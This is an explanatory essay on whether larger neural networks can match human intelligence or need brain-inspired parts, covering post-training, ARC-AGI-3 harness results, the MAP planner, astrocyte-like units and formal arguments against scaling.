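His theory also applies most directly to machines that learn from rewards, as he thinks brains do. Language models first learn by imitating human writing, much of which expresses concern for others, so a model can pick up considerate behaviour without any innate drive. Later training by reward might strengthen or weaken that behaviour, depending on what developers reward. If researchers worked out what the innate circuits compute, developers could try to build an equivalent into the rewards.

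## Larger networks compared with differently built ones

Developers rarely improve a model only by making it larger. They may also change its training, let it write out more reasoning before it answers, give it tools such as a web browser, or keep notes for it outside the network. A better score from a newer, larger model therefore doesn't show that size caused the improvement.

GPT-5 probably improved on GPT-4.5 with less training computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the two models' final training runs and attributes GPT-5's gains to post-training, the stage that follows pre-training on huge amounts of text. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million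 of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind, at about a ninth of the cost.

Computation still matters, because post-training also improves with more of it. Developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, because OpenAI ran more experiments. Epoch AI expects GPT-6's final training run to be larger than GPT-5's.

GPT-5 is evidence against relying on size alone, but it doesn't support the argument that networks are missing necessary brain parts. Reinforcement learning changes what a network learns from without adding a new kind of component. If it gives a network an ability that pre-training didn't, the network needed different training rather than a new component.

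### Models that differ mainly in size

The closest thing to a pure test of size is to compare models that one developer trained in much the same way. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Scores on general benchmarks rose with the computation used for pre-training. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4, did as well as this trend predicted or better. The Llama models aren't perfectly matched, because Meta trained the smallest ones partly to imitate larger ones.

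Larger scale improved GPT-4.5 about as much as the trend predicted, but other improvements gave better results for the money, so the model could still disappoint OpenAI. A data analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

General benchmarks are a poor test of control. A more relevant test came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. One of the 11 winning tasks, which Ian McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023, resembles the sentence test that frontal patients do badly on. The model has to end a well-known line with an unusual word, such as "music" after "Actions speak louder than". Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, because they had learned the line better and so had a stronger habit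 to override.

Jason Wei and colleagues then gave the 11 tasks to models from Google's PaLM family, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. On six tasks, performance fell as the models grew but rose again in the largest, while on four it kept falling. Scale can strengthen a habit before it strengthens the ability to resist it, so a researcher who tested only small and medium models would wrongly conclude that larger networks always lose control. The contest selected tasks because larger models did badly on them, so four failures out of 11 is not a typical rate.

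There is less evidence about social understanding. In experiments by Steele and colleagues, the larger models tracked beliefs better than the smaller ones, but most of them had also been trained differently.

Size also can't make up for every weakness of design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and uses gates to control what stays in a running memory. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped benefiting from further context after roughly 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving. This supports the weaker claim that scale alone isn't enough. It fits less well with the stronger claim that a prefrontal cortex is required, because LSTMs, with their gated memory, resemble neuroscientists' account of the prefrontal cortex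 more than transformers do.

### Near zero to near perfect on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of the same abilities as card sorting. The player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and must work out the rules and goal from the effects of each action. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The best score was 0.37% in the first version of the test's technical paper and 0.50% in the April version.

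A model's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, capped at 100%. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. The organisers planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions, so any level it solved would earn at least 4%. Scores below 1% therefore suggest that the early models failed to solve most levels. A model that solved every level but used 26% more actions than the human on each would score only 63%.

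Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

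The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that presents the game to a model, carries out the model's actions and controls its access to its earlier work. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes that it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses older material when the record gets long. OpenAI had already tried this combination on GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The table gives both models' scores.

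| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, and the other three figures come from ARC Prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though both the model and the harness differed between those two scores.

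Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added 55 points. The gain must come from the new network or its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from scale.

Changing only the harness, and not the network or its parameters, added 37 points to Astra's score. The gain did not come from spending more on computation, since the better run cost about $19,000 and the standard run $26,000. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so keeping earlier work available helped more than extra reasoning.

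People rely partly on the prefrontal cortex to keep in mind a goal and what they have worked out so far. The harness performs part of that function with stored text and a summary, so the result is evidence that a system needs the function but not the tissue. It also shows that a low score can come from how testers run a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the standard test. Most people would also play badly under that condition.

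A harness can also contain the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness that people had designed by hand for a particular game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, who created the test, therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Astra's 99.9% counts under this rule. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 scored almost perfectly with the company's software, but this result is harder to judge because the company tested its own product.

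Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games, because the format became public in March. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, and a private test would help settle it.

*ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report dated December (Faisal, 2026), states that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider's harness and that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline. If both figures hold up, a system small enough for a contest came close to, or passed, what a leading model achieved in the standard harness three months earlier, though the two may have faced different games. Added components don't always help. ARC Prize describes an earlier prize-winning entry,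 built on an open model with about 120 billion parameters, whose best run had all its added components switched off.

### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Ida Momennejad tried to copy prefrontal functions directly in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). The details below come from the preprint, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023). They had noticed that GPT-4 often planned a route through a door that didn't exist, although it could answer correctly when they asked about the door separately. This resembles goal neglect in patients with frontal lobe damage.

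The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) divides planning among six modules. One sets a subgoal and another proposes moves. A monitor checks each move against the rules and sends illegal ones back with an explanation. A predictor predicts the result of each legal move, and an evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain. The last module detects when the planner has reached the subgoal or the final goal. In its usual setting, MAP considers two possible moves and two continuations of each, then takes the move that leads to the best of the four outcomes.

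Mondal and colleagues match MAP's monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, its predictor and evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and its modules for subgoals and coordination to the front of the prefrontal cortex. But every module is GPT-4 with different instructions and up to three examples, so MAP reorganises an existing network without adding a new kind.

Researchers tested MAP on the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To make memorised solutions less useful, they replaced the disks with numbers in lists. GPT-4 solved 11% of the three-disk problems without examples and 46% with two. MAP solved 74% and never made an illegal move. On four-disk problems, which were harder than any of its examples, MAP solved 24%, compared with 1% for GPT-4 with examples.

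MAP's gains on other tasks varied. On planning problems with meaningless names for objects and actions, MAP scored 27%, while GPT-4 scored 11% when it wrote out its reasoning. When a blocked door forced a change of route, MAP scored 85% and GPT-4 scored 69%. But GPT-4 did better when the rewards in two rooms changed, solving 54% of the problems while MAP solved 48%. On 100 general questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, MAP led by only 3 points.

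MAP solved fewer of the three-disk problems when parts of it were removed. Without the monitor it solved 27%, and 31% of its moves were illegal. Without the search through future moves it solved 32%, and without subgoals 50%. The monitor's benefit is good evidence that a planner needs some way to catch its own errors.

MAP also used far more computation than GPT-4 alone, as the figures for the three-disk problems show. The earlier tree-of-thought method also has a model generate and compare several possible steps.

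| Method | Calls to GPT-4 per problem | Tokens read and written | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two examples | 1 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Tree-of-thought | 46 | 34,200 | 6% |
| MAP | 149 | 123,600 | 74% |
| MAP, reusing earlier outputs | 42 | 50,000 | 77% |

Tree-of-thought made slightly more calls than the efficient version of MAP but solved far fewer problems, so extra computation alone doesn't explain MAP's success. The two methods' computation wasn't exactly equal, because MAP still processed more text. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4 use the same number of tokens, about 50,000, to produce many complete solutions and check each one. Mondal and colleagues didn't report this comparison.

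MAP built from Llama3-70B, a smaller model, solved 50% of the three-disk problems, about as many as GPT-4 solved when given examples. Good organisation can therefore make up for some lack of size, but it requires many more calls to the model.

People did part of the planner's work. Mondal and colleagues wrote instructions for each task and gave MAP a strategy for finding subgoals in the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4 improved to at most 50% with the same strategy, so the strategy wasn't MAP's main advantage. They also left out the subgoal module on the route problems and the search on the hardest planning problems. A person's brain has to select the abilities a task needs without this help. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* addresses this by modelling the prefrontal cortex as a recurrent network that learns which computation other parts of the brain should perform, though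 those parts are fixed in advance.

Newer models have learned some of this organisation without separate modules. In 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. Training had closed the original gap on three disks, which the models handled easily, but they failed with ten or more. A ten-disk tower needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, so some failures may come from the difficulty of writing out a very long answer without a mistake. The Decoder notes that chain-of-thought, or written reasoning, followed the same path, starting as a prompting technique and later becoming part of how models work.

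### Networks with astrocyte-like units

One possible test of the claim about glia is to add imitation astrocytes to a network. In *Characterizing Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Astrocyte-Like Units*, Yang, Gates and colleagues (2025) built networks of units that send brief spikes, as neurons do, and added slower-responding units to imitate astrocytes. Given 50 time steps of the Lorenz system, the networks had to predict the next 50. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. The connections among the spiking units were random and fixed, and training adjusted the part that turned their activity into a prediction.

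In an ordinary unit of this kind, an incoming spike raises the activity at once, and the activity then fades. If the activity keeps 90% of its value at each step, a spike of size 1 produces activity of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. In an astrocyte-like unit, the spike starts a current that fades slowly, so the activity keeps building for a while. If the current also keeps 90% of its value at each step, the same spike produces activity of 1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.9 and so on, with a peak after about nine steps. The astrocyte-like unit also doesn't reset after it has become active, so it can go on influencing other units.

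Yang and colleagues tested networks with 10 to 400 neuron-like units and 1 to 3.25 astrocyte-like units per neuron-like unit. Networks learned fastest when this ratio was about 2 to 1. But adding astrocyte-like units also made the networks bigger, which weakens the evidence that astrocytes themselves help. A network with 100 neuron-like units has 200 units at the lowest ratio and 425 at the highest. When Yang and colleagues used a statistical method that drops redundant predictors, only the total number of units remained as a predictor of learning speed. The separate numbers of neurons and astrocytes did not reliably improve the prediction.

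They also conclude that mixed networks learn better than networks of neurons alone, but the ratios they describe start at 1 to 1, which leaves out networks without astrocyte-like units. The improvement was more in speed over the first ten rounds of training than in final accuracy. Nothing about the slow unit is specific to glia. A designer could call it a slow neuron, and LSTMs already store information over both short and long periods.

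Ana Porto-Pazos and colleagues made a better-matched comparison in 2011. Their artificial astrocytes strengthened the connections of repeatedly active units and weakened those of quiet ones. On small classification problems, such as telling species of iris apart, networks with these astrocytes did better than networks without them, even when the ordinary networks had more neurons or more layers. This suggests that a slow rule for adjusting connections can provide a benefit beyond that of the extra units it requires.

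But classifying irises is far from general intelligence, and results from small networks may not hold in large ones. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten network designs at a range of sizes and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. To support the claim about glia, researchers would have to train large models with and without an astrocyte-like rule, using the same amount of computation and tuning for each. An advantage on unfamiliar problems would show that the rule helps. If ordinary networks of any practical size failed to catch up, that would be evidence that scale can't replace the rule.

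### Arguments that scale cannot be enough

*Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*, a short 2020 paper by Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio, is the closest scholarly work to the claim that human-level intelligence requires a prefrontal cortex. They noted that AI was weak at reasoning, learning rules, planning and coping with situations unlike its training, and that people rely on the prefrontal cortex for much the same things. They wanted engineers to borrow the region's computational principles, so the title means that deep learning needs the region's functions, not its tissue.

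Similar failures don't prove a similar cause. A network might plan badly because it was trained on few worked plans, because it must answer at once, or because it lacks a controller, and only the last would call for something like a prefrontal cortex. Transformers have since learned a version of prefrontal gating through training alone. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) still suggests that missing prefrontal control may explain weak planning, but considers it unclear whether scaling will plateau. He proposes training existing kinds of network on recordings of human brain activity, which would change the data without adding any biological part to the network.

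Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects more specifically that errors accumulate in language models because they produce an answer one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 100 tokens stays on course with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.004%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can't recover from an error. A model that notices a mistake and goes back can recover from many errors, and reasoning models sometimes do this. The chance of an error also varies between tokens, since most tokens in a sentence allow several good choices.

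LeCun proposed an alternative in 2022, with separate modules for perceiving, predicting the effects of actions, judging outcomes and configuring the other modules for the task. He suggested that people have a single adjustable "world model engine" in the prefrontal cortex. But his modules are also artificial neural networks, so if he is right, developers would have to change the design but could do so without brain tissue.

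In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows too fast for any computer. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with a suitable action. Her learning method has to produce a program of limited length that does better than guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible actions are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by only a small margin.

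The proof connects this task to a problem already known to be very hard, which is to tell whether a short program fits a set of examples perfectly or no short program does much better than guessing. If a fast learning method existed, we could solve that problem quickly by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing. We could then also quickly solve every problem in NP, a huge class of problems whose answers are easy to check but often seem hard to find. Most computer scientists think this can't be done, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method doesn't exist.

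Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible source of examples, including ones that look almost random, but human behaviour is one particular source and is highly structured. Similarly, finding factors of a huge number is hard in general but easy if the number ends in zero. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" behaviour and an account of what a given learning system can learn easily. His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn.

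Even if the theorem were sound, it would do little to support the original argument, because it covers every method of learning from such data, whatever the network looks like. It would rule out a trained network with astrocyte-like units just as firmly as a larger transformer.

Many experts doubt scaling for less formal reasons. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. It's unclear whether they counted reinforcement learning and written reasoning, which were already in use, as current approaches. They also hadn't seen the results of 2026. The survey is good evidence that doubts about scale are common in the field, but not that the doubters think glia or a prefrontal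 cortex is what's missing.

On the opposing view, a general network develops the missing functions when it gets enough training. The best-known defence of this view is a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that made better use of growing computing power repeatedly beat programs with human knowledge built in. Wang and colleagues' finding that control improved in larger models fits this pattern, as does trained reasoning catching up with hand-built planning on the three-disk tower.

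But the general methods Sutton favours are learning and search, and search uses a network rather than enlarging it. The history he recounts is a reason to bet against parts copied in detail from the brain, but not a reason to think that one design will do everything. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Momennejad says that intelligence evolved several times to suit different environments, so a single system trained from end to end to solve every new problem seems untenable "at least at this point". She would rather combine components that each do one thing well.

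### Learning after deployment

Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use what it reads during a conversation, but its parameters don't change, whereas people keep learning from experience throughout their lives. This difference is one of the better objections to relying on scale alone, because no amount of earlier training can teach a network about an event that hasn't happened yet.

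A network can be trained further, but it may lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) describe this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in *Lost in Translation*. It happens because the same parameters are used for many tasks. If an old task needs a weight of 2 and a new task does best with −1, ordinary training on the new task moves the weight to −1, and the network can no longer do the old task.

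One remedy for forgetting adds a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks rely on. If the error on the new task is (w + 1)² and the penalty is 3(w − 2)², the total is lowest when w is 1.25. Performance on the old task drops much less than it would without the penalty, and training can make up for the compromise by changing weights that matter only to the new task. Another remedy mixes old examples in with the new ones. Scale also seems to help, since Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pre-trained networks forgot less.

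A system can also learn without changing its parameters by keeping notes and reading them later, as Astra does within a game. This works well for facts and rules that can be put into words, but it may work less well for skills that take long practice. A system with years of notes also needs a good way to find the right ones.

Neither remedy comes from the prefrontal cortex in particular. In people, forming lasting memories of events depends heavily on the hippocampus, although glia affect how well mice retain what they learn. A person can remain intelligent after losing the ability to form lasting memories of events. Henry Molaison lost that ability in 1953, when surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. His IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could still reason well about what was in front of him, but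 he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life.
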